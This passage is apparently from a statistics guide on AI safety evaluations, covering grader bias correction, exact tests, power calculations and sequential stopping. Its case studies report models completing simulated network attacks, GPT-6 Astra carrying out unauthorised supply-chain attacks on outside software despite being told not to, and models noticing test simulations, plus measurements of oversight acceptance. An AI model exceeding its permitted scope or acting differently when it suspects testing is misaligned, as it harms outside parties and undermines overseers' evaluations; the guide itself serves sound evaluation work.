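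At low failure rates, the corrected rate depends mostly on specificity. If the reported rate is 9.25% and the true specificity is 93% instead of 95%, the corrected failure rate falls from 5% to 2.7%. Measuring specificity to within two points takes about 450 human-checked passes. If the reported rate is below the assumed rate of false flags, the correction gives a negative number. An interval around the corrected rate also has to include the uncertainty in both error rates, which the formula leaves out.

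### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids having to carry error rates over from an earlier check. The grader scores every trial, and people label a random sample of the same trials. The difference between the human and grader rates on that sample is an estimate of the grader's bias. In its basic form, the corrected rate is

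grader's rate on all trials + (human rate − grader's rate, both on the labelled sample)

Suppose the grader flags 14% of 2,000 replies. People label a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 and find 10 failures (5%), while the grader flagged 28 (14%). The human rate is nine points lower, so the corrected rate for all 2,000 replies is 14% − 9%, or 5%. The tester doesn't need to know why the grader was wrong, but the labels have to be accurate and the sample random.

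The basic form can be less precise than ignoring the grader. If the grader in this example missed one of the ten real failures and wrongly flagged 19 passes, the standard error of the corrected rate is a little over 2 points. The 200 human labels alone give about 1.5. A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the grader's scores a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the weighted estimate is worth:

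effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all trials))

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.25, so the 200 human labels combined with the grader's verdicts give about the same precision as 259 human labels alone. If the grader wrongly flagged only 5% of passes, ρ² would be 0.41 and the equivalent number would be about 316. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

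He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or version compared. That is few for a safety test, because if 5% of replies are failures, there is a 21% chance that 30 labelled replies contain none. The labelled replies must also be separate from any the tester used to improve the grader's instructions. Otherwise the grader will look more accurate on the sample than it is on the rest.

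### False findings despite high agreement

Many researchers measure a grader's agreement with people on a sample, then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo's simulations show that this can produce many false findings even when agreement is high. For pass/fail data, he measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Higher kappa reduced the risk of a false finding, but in one setting a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", came with false alarms in about 37% of tests instead of the intended 5%. For most agreement measures on five-point scores, false findings were most common at values between 0.80 and 0.90.

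Overall agreement can be high even if most of the errors affect one version and push its rate in one direction. In the example, the grader matches human grades on about 95% of the old version's replies and 90% of the new version's, but still produces a false increase of almost five points.

Arawjo also demonstrates this with real data. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and he averaged their scores. Agreement with human raters was 0.66 on a version of kappa for graded scores, which is usually called "substantial". The averaged scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). After he applied a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). He repeated the correction with 300 random samples of human-scored essays,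 and only 3.7% of them led to a false finding.

The bias can also hide a real change. In another demonstration, with synthetic data, a new version of a job interview practice tool gave written feedback that was 1.5 points out of 25 better but also shorter, and the grader favoured longer text. The grader's scores showed a difference of −0.08 points. Correcting them with 15 human labels per version gave an estimate of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The grader's agreement with the human labels was 0.83.

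### When a constant bias cancels

Kaplan argues that a test for change largely avoids this problem. If the same grader scores the model before and after an update, the grader's biases affect both results, and "they cancel in the comparison". The grader only needs to understand the task well enough to rate the answers, so it can be less capable than the model it grades.

This is correct when the error rates stay the same. With constant sensitivity and specificity,

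reported change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

If the true rate doesn't change, the reported rate changes only by chance. If the true rate does change, the reported rate moves in the same direction but by less. With a grader that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, an increase from 5% to 10% appears as an increase of 4.25 points, so the test has less power than it would with a perfect grader.

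The bias doesn't cancel if the update changes how often the grader is wrong. This happened in Arawjo's length example, and a safety update can easily make refusals shorter, longer or more explanatory. Replacing the grader between tests has the same effect, as does a silent update by its provider. Kaplan acknowledges that a grader will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. He supports the cancellation argument with a comparison of two samples from one unchanged model, which showed no difference on average. Because both samples have the same style, this comparison can't reveal a bias that appears only when the style changes.

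In Kaplan's own results, the grader forced replies based on a misunderstanding of the question into one of the available categories. When he excluded these replies, the main findings held, but three marginal ones were no longer significant, including an apparent five-point improvement. The cancellation argument is therefore more convincing for his large effects, such as a 30-point decline, than for differences of a few points.

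Kaplan and Messing measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about how much graders matter. Kaplan kept one grader and found that its inconsistency caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. That is closer to the situation of a team that tracks its own model with a fixed grader. Messing asked how much a single score would move if the grader changed, which is closer to what a reader faces when comparing scores from two laboratories.

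Checking whether the bias is constant takes many labels, since wrong-flag rates of 5% and 10% are hard to tell apart with 100 human-checked passes per version. When failures are rare, it often takes less work to have people review every flagged reply without knowing which version wrote it. In the earlier example, with 1,000 trials per version, they would read about 92 flagged replies from the old version and 140 from the new one, and confirm 45 from each, which would remove the false increase. The reviewers would also need a random sample of unflagged replies, because a grader that began to miss more failures would make the new version look safer.

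Repeated prompts complicate the correction, because a grader that misjudges one reply to a prompt will probably misjudge similar replies to it. Arawjo's evalstats software can't yet combine prediction-powered inference with repeated runs, and it needs at least 50 graded items. People can grade every reply in a test with only 20. Arawjo recommends mixing human and model grading only when the full set is too large or too expensive to grade by hand.

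## Testing whether two versions differ

In reliably graded tests, the old version of the model passed 18 of 20 adversarial prompts and the new version passed 15, a fall of 15 percentage points. If an unchanged model with an underlying pass rate of 80% were tested twice, with 20 trials each time, the two results would differ by three or more passes about 32% of the time, so the fall could easily be chance. But nobody knows the underlying rate, so the tester needs a method that doesn't depend on guessing it.

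### Fisher's exact test

Ronald Fisher's exact test avoids the unknown rate by taking the total number of failures as given. The two versions together failed 7 of 40 trials. If both have the same underlying rate, every way of choosing which 7 of the 40 trials failed is equally likely. The probability that exactly *k* of the 7 failures fall to the old version is then

C(20, k) × C(20, 7 − k) / C(40, 7)

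The old version failed 2 trials and the new version failed 5. Of the 18,643,560 possible ways to distribute the 7 failures, 190 × 15,504 = 2,945,760 give that split, or 15.8%. The reverse split, with 5 failures for the old version and 2 for the new, is equally likely.

| Split of the 7 failures, either way round | Probability if the versions have the same rate |
|---|---|
| 0 and 7 | 0.8% |
| 1 and 6 | 8.3% |
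| 2 and 5 (observed) | 31.6% |
| 3 and 4 | 59.3% |

The two-sided p-value is the total probability of every split no more likely than the observed one. Here that is 0.8% + 8.3% + 31.6%, so p is about 0.41, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the versions were the same, a split at least this uneven would occur about 41% of the time, which is different from a 41% chance that the versions are the same.

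A team that cares only about declines can count the splits in that direction alone, which gives a one-sided p of 0.20. It has to choose this before seeing the results, because switching to a one-sided test afterwards doubles the chance of a false alarm.

With 20 trials per version, the new version has to do much worse before the two-sided test gives a p-value below 0.05:

| Old version passes | New version must pass no more than | p at that result |
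|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 15 | 0.047 |
| 19 of 20 | 13 | 0.044 |
| 18 of 20 | 11 | 0.031 |
| 17 of 20 | 10 | 0.041 |

### Why Fisher's test is cautious, and Boschloo's alternative

With 7 failures in total, only a 0–7 split gives a p-value below 0.05. If the model hasn't changed, that split has a probability of 0.8%, so the false alarm rate is well below the intended 5%. The rate is also below 5% at other totals. For two 20-trial tests of an unchanged model, the overall rate is about 2.3% if the underlying pass rate is 80%, and 1.2% if it is 90%. Because the test is this strict, it is also less likely to detect a real change.

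R. D. Boschloo proposed a less conservative exact test in 1970. It first computes Fisher's p-value for every possible pair of results. Then, for one assumed common pass rate, it adds up the binomial probabilities of all pairs whose Fisher p-value is no larger than the observed one. It repeats this for every common rate between 0 and 100%, and the largest total is Boschloo's p-value. For 18 against 15 passes, the p-value is about 0.27, reached at a common rate of 50%.

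Boschloo's test never gives a higher p-value than Fisher's, and its false alarm rate still can't exceed 5%. It suits AI tests because the tester normally fixes the number of trials for each version but not the total number of failures. In SciPy, `fisher_exact([[18, 15], [2, 5]])` and `boschloo_exact([[18, 15], [2, 5]])` run the two tests. Neither result is significant here, but when the p-values are close to 0.05, one could be significant and the other not, so the tester should choose a test in advance.

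### An interval for the size of the change

A p-value doesn't show how large the change might be. Robert Newcombe's 1998 method gives a 95% interval for the difference by combining the Wilson limits of the two separate rates:

smallest fall = observed fall − √( (old rate − old lower limit)² + (new upper limit − new rate)² )

largest fall = observed fall + √( (old upper limit − old rate)² + (new rate − new lower limit)² )

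The Wilson intervals calculated earlier are 69.9% to 97.2% for the old version and 53.1% to 88.8% for the new one. The observed fall is 15 points, and the two square roots are 24.4 and 23.0 points. The interval for the fall therefore runs from about −9 to 38 points, where a negative value means a rise.

The interval for the difference in pass rates includes zero, which agrees with Fisher's test, but it also includes a fall of 30 percentage points, which most developers would treat as an emergency. A non-significant result means that the test did not rule out "no change", and these data do not rule out a fall that large either.

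A much larger test can give the same p-value but support a very different conclusion. If the old version passed 1,800 of 2,000 trials and the new version 1,783, Fisher's p is again about 0.41, but Newcombe's interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 3. That interval is good evidence against a large decline, which the p-value alone doesn't show.

Newcombe's method also works when both versions pass every trial. With 20 trials each, its interval for the change in pass rate runs from −16 to +16 percentage points.

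### Why comparing two intervals by eye misleads

Two versions can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, though many readers take overlap to mean that there is no real difference. Suppose the old version passes 70 of 100 trials and the new one passes 55 of 100. The Wilson intervals, 60% to 78% and 45% to 64%, overlap by about four points. Yet Fisher's test gives p = 0.04, and Newcombe's interval for the fall is about 2 to 28 points. Arawjo lists reading overlapping error bars by eye among common practices and says it "does not answer the question".

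Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is too strict a test because it allows for both results being far off in opposite directions at once. If the two rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96, or 3.92, standard errors. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times as large, so a gap of 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors is already significant at the 0.05 level. Waiting for the intervals to separate therefore amounts to using a threshold of about 0.006. If the intervals don't overlap, though, Newcombe's interval for the difference always excludes zero.

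Some readers make the opposite error of checking whether the new version's pass rate falls outside the old version's interval. This check ignores the chance variation in the new result. In reasonably large tests of equal size, it would flag an unchanged model as different about 17% of the time.

Published comparisons are often unclear about whether a margin of error applies to each rate or to the difference between them. On AISI's hardest category of standalone hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder describes the gap as within the statistical margin of error, which could mean either. The percentages would fit 75 and 72 successes in 105 runs per model (21 tasks with five runs each, for example). If so, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.76, even before allowing for repeated runs of the same task.

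### When both versions answer the same prompts

Fisher's test treats the two sets of trials as independent. Evaluators usually give both versions the same prompts, and then they can compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the 20 prompts came out like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 14 | 4 |
| Old version fails | 1 | 1 |

The totals are still 18 and 15. The versions agree on 15 prompts, so only the other five can show which is better, and the old version did better on four of those. The exact McNemar test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each changed verdict was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least four heads in five tosses is (5 + 1)/32, or 18.75%. Doubling it to allow for either direction gives p = 0.375. In SciPy, this is `binomtest(4, 5)`.

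If all *m* changes go the same way, the p-value is 2 × 0.5ᵐ. Five changes give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a tester needs at least six changes in the same direction for a p-value below 0.05, however many prompts the test contains. If one change goes the other way, the tester needs eight in the original direction. With totals of 18 and 15, no arrangement of the verdicts gives a significant result, since the p-value ranges from 0.25 (three changes, all for the worse) to 0.45 (five for the worse and two for the better).

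Pairing barely helps in this example, because the versions disagree about as often as two unrelated sets of results would. It helps much more when the new version fails nearly everything the old one failed and some other prompts as well. Suppose the old version passes 90 of 100 prompts and the new one passes 82. Fisher's test, which uses only these totals, gives p = 0.15. But if the new version failed eight prompts that the old one passed, and passed none that the old one failed, the McNemar test gives p = 2/256, or about 0.008. Running the McNemar test requires a record of how each version did on each prompt.

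The exact McNemar test is conservative for the same reason as Fisher's. Arawjo's evalstats software uses a variant called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the exact observed split from the p-value. In the 20-prompt example, p falls from 0.375 to 0.22, and five changes are enough for significance if all are in the same direction. The mid-p version does not strictly guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%.

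The interval in evalstats uses a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each of the two counts of changed verdicts before applying a simple formula. In the example, the interval runs from a fall of 37 points to a rise of 9, almost the same as Newcombe's. If each version answers each prompt several times, neither McNemar's test nor this interval applies directly, but the tester can treat the change in pass rate on each prompt as one data point.

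### The probability that one version is better

A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that the old version has the higher underlying pass rate. With uniform priors, the posterior distributions are Beta(19, 3) for the old version and Beta(16, 6) for the new. Software draws thousands of pairs of rates, one from each distribution, and the old version's rate is higher in about 88% of them. The differences within pairs also give a 95% credible interval for the new version's change in pass rate, which runs from a rise of about 9 points to a fall of about 37.

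An 88% probability that the new version is worse sounds more alarming than a p-value of 0.41, but both come from the same 40 trials. The uniform priors rule out exactly equal pass rates, so the calculation always assumes that one version is better. As calculated earlier, an unchanged model with an 80% pass rate will show a gap this large in nearly a third of comparisons. A team that rolled back its model every time the probability reached 88% would often do so when the new version was no worse.

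Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors, a result Patricia Altham proved in 1969. This explains much of the gap between the two approaches. In the running example, these priors add one failure to the old version's results and one pass to the new version's, which favours the version that did worse. This lowers the probability that the old version is better from 88% to 80%, and the remaining 20% is exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value.

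### How the methods perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues also tested methods for comparing two models, drawing both underlying rates from uniform distributions. In small tests, the intervals from the simple formula contained the true difference far less often than they should. The Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as intended at every size from 3 to 100 trials.

Bowyer and colleagues assessed Fisher's test through the interval it gives for the odds ratio. The odds are passes divided by failures, so the observed odds ratio between the versions is (18/2) / (15/5), or 3. Fisher's intervals are guaranteed to contain the true ratio at least 95% of the time, but in small tests they did so considerably more often because they were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian interval for small tests. They consider Newcombe's interval better than the simple formula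 but harder to use because, they say, standard libraries lack it. However, Python's statsmodels library includes it as `confint_proportions_2indep`.

For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried performed badly in small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates how strongly the two versions' results are correlated, but consider the simpler unpaired Bayesian interval a reasonable substitute. Arawjo tested more methods and found that, in his simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method, controlled false alarms better, and ran much faster. Bowyer and colleagues averaged performance over many underlying pass rates, while Arawjo also looked at the rates where each method did worst. For a safety test with pass rates near 100%, the worst cases matter more than the average, which favours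 Bonett–Price.

All these calculations assume that the verdicts are correct and that the tester chose a single comparison in advance. A tester who compares many models or categories needs a stricter threshold.

### Three runs in ten against six in ten

In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. A higher pass rate on this test means a more dangerous capability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and was the first model to finish it at all. In May a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished it in 6 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

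The completion rate doubled between the two checkpoints, with ten runs of each, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.37 and Boschloo's gives p = 0.26. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 60, so the results are compatible with no change and with a large one. With uniform priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher underlying rate is about 90%.

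The known test conditions were the same for both checkpoints. Each had ten attempts on the same range, and both accounts show results up to 100 million tokens per run. The token budget matters because AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Neither account states whether the software that ran the agent stayed the same. Other comparisons on the April chart are less even. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

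In a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", the newer checkpoint completed an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, this comparison alone gives p = 0.21, and an exact test that combines the two simulations, comparing the checkpoints within each one, gives p = 0.07. The combined result makes an improvement the more likely explanation, but its p-value is still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

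Counting completed steps could be more informative than counting finished runs, because a run that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 3 both count as unfinished. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The newer checkpoint finished six of its ten runs, so it averaged at least 19 steps even if the other four runs completed none. If those four also averaged 18, its average would be about 26.

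That calculation assumes the unfinished runs were similar, which is what a tester would want to find out. With the step count of each run, and not only the averages, the tester could shuffle the 20 counts at random between the two checkpoints many times and see how often the difference in averages is at least as large as the real one. The tester can't treat 220 steps out of 320 as 320 independent trials, because a model can usually reach a later step only after completing the earlier ones.

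### When a dozen runs are enough

A few trials can be enough to show that two versions differ if the difference is extreme. In December 2026 AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a better defended simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur doesn't say how many attempts it made, but two failures would be enough to show a difference from either newer model (Fisher's test, p = 0.01).

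This holds only if all three models faced the same test. A configuration error gave the two Astra models more initial access than AISI intended, so GPT-5.6 Sol would need to have had the same extra access.

The two newer models both have pass rates of 100%, so pass rates can't separate them, though other measures might. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. As with the step counts, testing that difference would require the figures for each run.

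### Testing 29.2% against 6.3% without the counts

In September 2026 AISI reported on OpenAI models that were supposed to solve a simulated hacking challenge without touching anything outside it. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, tampering with outside software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

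That account gives no run counts, and neither does *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which presents the main result as 29% against 6%. The paper describes 100 scenarios with five runs each, and also analyses 10 of those scenarios separately, so each model probably had about 450 or 500 runs. The exact counts can't be worked out from this. For example, 146 out of 500 is 29.2%, but no whole number out of 450 or 500 gives 6.3%.

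Suppose, pessimistically, that there were only 90 scenarios and all five runs of a scenario always had the same outcome. Each model would then have only 90 independent results, with about 26 attacks for one model and 6 for the other. Fisher's test would give p = 0.0001, and Newcombe's interval for the difference would be 11 to 33 points. Even 30 independent results per model, with 9 attacks against 2, would give p = 0.04. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for this gap, though not for the gap between the two Mythos checkpoints.

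The choice of scenarios can't explain the difference either. The 10 scenarios in the separate analysis were those where GPT-6 Astra misbehaved most in early testing, so including them would tend to raise its rate. But if there were 500 runs in total and all 50 from those scenarios were attacks, removing those 50 would still leave GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, while GPT-5.6 Sol could be at most 7%.

Souly and colleagues publish counts for one related comparison. On the 10 selected scenarios, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Treating all 99 runs as independent gives a p-value below 0.0001, but they come from only 10 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, each set is equivalent to about 17 independent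 runs, and comparing 9 of 17 with 1 of 17 gives p = 0.007. If the five runs of a scenario always agreed, the comparison would be about 5 of 10 with 1 of 10, giving p = 0.14.

Comparing the two conditions scenario by scenario would be better. If the attack rate fell in all ten scenarios, the coin-toss calculation from the McNemar test would give p = 0.002.

Even a very small p-value doesn't show why the models differ. GPT-6 Astra may be more willing to attack outsiders, or it may be better at finishing an attack once it starts. Souly and colleagues note that many runs stalled at an earlier stage, for instance because the model couldn't solve the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. A less capable model that was equally willing to attack would therefore complete fewer attacks.

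The models may also differ in how often they notice that the environment is simulated and how they respond when they do. Souly and colleagues believe this may have driven some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. More runs would narrow the interval around the 23-point gap, but they would not show how much of the gap would remain outside a simulation.

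## Choosing the number of trials and when to stop

With 20 trials per version, a difference between 18 passes and 15 could easily be due to chance. The tester could have known this before the test, because the number of trials, the old version's pass rate and the accepted false alarm rate determine how large a change a test can reliably detect.

### The size of change a test can detect

To detect a change from pass rate *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each version needs about this many independent trials:

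n = ( 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power, which would be 1.28 for 90% power. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.990 and 0.421, so n = 1.411² / 0.1², or about 199 trials per version. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 686 trials per version.

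The formula relies on the normal approximation. Fisher's exact test is stricter and needs about 219 trials per version to detect the same 10-point fall. The difference between the two methods matters most when there are few trials.

| Trials per version | Detectable fall from 90%, by the formula | Detectable fall from 90%, Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 points | 67 points |
| 20 | 39 points | 43 points |
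| 50 | 23 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 15 points | 16 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 10.5 points |

*80% power, two-sided 5% level. The last two Fisher figures use a standard correction to the formula.*

With 20 trials per version, the underlying pass rate would have to drop from 90% in the old version to 47% in the new one for Fisher's test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the pass rate fell to 80%, the test would have only about a 7% chance of detecting it.

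Detecting a change in a rare failure requires a far larger test. Kaur calculates that detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate takes about 4,670 prompts per model. A test using HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, would detect that halving less than 19% of the time. At a failure rate of 8%, four of the eight test sets in Kaur's audit are large enough to detect a halving.

All these figures assume independent trials. If the tester runs each prompt ten times and the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the tester needs about 1,095 trials, spread over 110 prompts, to match 199 independent ones.

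Comparing a measured rate with a known one takes fewer trials than comparing two measured rates, because only one rate varies by chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) plans a test of whether a grader changes its verdicts more often than the 5% expected from rerunning it alone. Detecting a rise to 10% takes 185 items, whereas detecting the same difference between two measured rates would take about 435 trials for each. This advantage disappears if the "known" rate comes from an earlier test of similar size.

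### How pairing reduces the number

If both versions answer the same prompts, the number needed depends on how often their verdicts differ. For McNemar's test, with *D* as the share of prompts on which they differ and *d* as the change in pass rate, the formula is

n = ( 1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²) )² / d²

Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 80%. If the verdicts are unrelated, they differ on 26% of prompts, and the test needs about 202 prompts. If they differ on 14% (12% worse and 2% better), it needs 108. If every changed verdict is for the worse, it needs 77. The tester can estimate *D*, the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ, from a small pilot.

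Leaving *D* out can give a misleading sample size. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned a paired test of a safety layer for chatbots and set a minimum of 197 conversations per model, based on a standardised effect size of 0.2 (equivalent, for example, to a rise from 83% to 90%). For that rise, McNemar's test would need about 114 conversations if every change were an improvement, but about 400 if the verdicts with and without the safety layer were unrelated.

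Averaging several answers per question also helps, as the earlier discussion of prediction noise showed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example of Miller's in which this cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Larsen found that labelling a prompt from one reply matched the majority verdict of 20 replies 92.5% of the time, rising to 95% with three replies. Those figures apply only to the label on each prompt, so three replies per prompt do not make up for having too few prompts.

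### Why weak tests exaggerate changes

A weak test usually misses a real change, and when it does detect one, it makes the change look too big. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014).

Suppose a model's true pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, and the tester runs 20 trials per version. An observed fall is significant under Fisher's test only if it is at least 25 points, so every significant fall is at least two and a half times the true one. Significant falls average about 31 points, three times the true fall. About one significant result in a hundred shows an improvement instead, which Gelman and Carlin call a type S (sign) error. With 199 trials per version, the average significant fall would be about 11 points.

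A team that sees a significant 30-point drop in a 20-trial test should therefore expect a smaller drop when it repeats the test with new prompts. In a pilot for the study of drifting models described earlier, Kaplan found that harmful fine-tuning lowered the pass rate on one group of questions by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. In the main experiment, which used new questions, the drop was 12 points. Kaplan had expected some shrinkage because the group was selected for its large drop in the pilot.

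### Running the same model twice

A tester can also measure chance variation directly by testing an unchanged model twice and comparing the results. Any difference in this null test comes from the model's randomness, the grader or a fault in the test. Kaplan had 40 model configurations answer every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

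The two runs in a null test should differ in every way that the runs in the real comparison do, except for the change being tested. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different server instances, its pass rate varied by up to about 3 points. A null test on a single server would not have shown this variation, which matters because some of Kaplan's comparisons were between models on different servers.

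A null test can also expose errors in the testing software. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested ways of making models cheaper to run. One condition used a copy of the model stored at 4-bit precision to draft tokens and the full model to check them. The checking rule mathematically guarantees the same distribution of replies as the full model alone, so any real difference in quality had to come from the software. During development, this test caught two defects that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

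Passing a null test, which compares two runs of an unchanged model, doesn't validate every part of an interval. An update may change the model's behaviour on some questions and not others, and the null test doesn't include that variation.

### A test with a stated resolution

Kaplan's October 2026 study tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of questions. One set tests whether the model turns down chances to gain more resources or autonomy than its task needs, and another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. These two sets each have 30 questions with six paraphrases per question, or 180 prompts. The third set has 35 single harmful requests from HarmBench.

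Kaplan computes each interval from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of whole questions. The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

*Smallest detectable change in percentage points, for one representative comparison per row.*

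The test is most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning on because that model passes about 95% of the self-interest prompts, compared with about 63% for Llama, and rates near 100% vary less. Detecting a 5-point change in the self-interest pass rate for Llama, or for Qwen with reasoning off, would take 50 to 140 questions. The test is least sensitive on the 35 harmful requests, so a team that relied on them alone could miss a fall of 10 points or more.

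When a comparison shows no significant change, Kaplan reports a bound, which is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Qwen with reasoning on scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest after fine-tuning on medical advice that was 75% harmful than after fine-tuning on correct advice. The 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound was ±2.9 points. Llama fine-tuned on correct advice scored 2.2 points lower than the unmodified model, with a bound of ±8.6 points. Neither change was significant, but only the first result rules out a 5-point change.

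Even the narrower bound applies only to the configuration tested. With reasoning switched off, the same Qwen model scored 30 points lower than its counterpart trained on correct advice.

### Showing that nothing important changed

A developer often wants to show that an update did not make the model less safe. A non-significant difference can't show that, as the comparison of 18 passes with 15 made clear.

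Before an equivalence test, the tester chooses a margin, which is the largest change that would not matter in practice. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall larger than the margin and one to rule out a rise larger than the margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin, and the tester can call the versions equivalent.

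In the September paper on cheaper ways of running models, Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the run. With 220 prompts, four of the seven conditions met it, including a version of the model stored at 4-bit precision. In the October study, Kaplan used ±5 percentage points as a reference, but acknowledges computing the bounds afterwards and not fixing that threshold beforehand. Publishing the bound partly solves this problem, since readers can compare it with their own margin.

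Suppose both versions have an underlying pass rate of 90% and the margin is 5 points. About 617 independent trials per version would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence. A margin of 10 points would need about 155. A developer who only needs to rule out a fall of more than 5 points can use just one of the two tests, with about 445 trials per version. With 20 trials per version, the 90% interval would extend about 16 points either side of the observed difference, which is more than any margin most developers would accept.

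A tester who set no margin can still report how large a difference a null result could have missed. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) found a difference of 0.009 on a score averaging about 0.73, and calculated that its 172 cases could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It concluded that the result fitted a small effect at least as well as no effect, and estimated that detecting a difference of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. But the observed difference is mostly noise, so a larger test is better sized to detect the smallest difference that would matter.

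### What happens if the tester keeps looking

Suppose a team runs 20 trials per version, finds no significant difference, runs 20 more and checks again, intending to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated that, for normally distributed data, five equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise the overall false alarm rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, an unchanged model would eventually appear to have changed. Repeated checks also raise the false alarm rate of Fisher's test, though from a lower starting point, because its rate for a single check is below 5% in small samples.

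*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the coverage of ordinary confidence intervals holds only if the number of queries is fixed in advance, and can fail if the results determine when the tester stops. The simplest remedy is to choose the number of trials beforehand, run them all and test once.

Medical researchers often need to stop a trial early if a treatment is clearly working or causing harm, so they plan a few looks at the data and use a stricter p-value threshold than the usual 0.05 at each one. With five looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each one. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method starts with a threshold of about 0.000005 and relaxes it to 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and finally 0.041. Both methods keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

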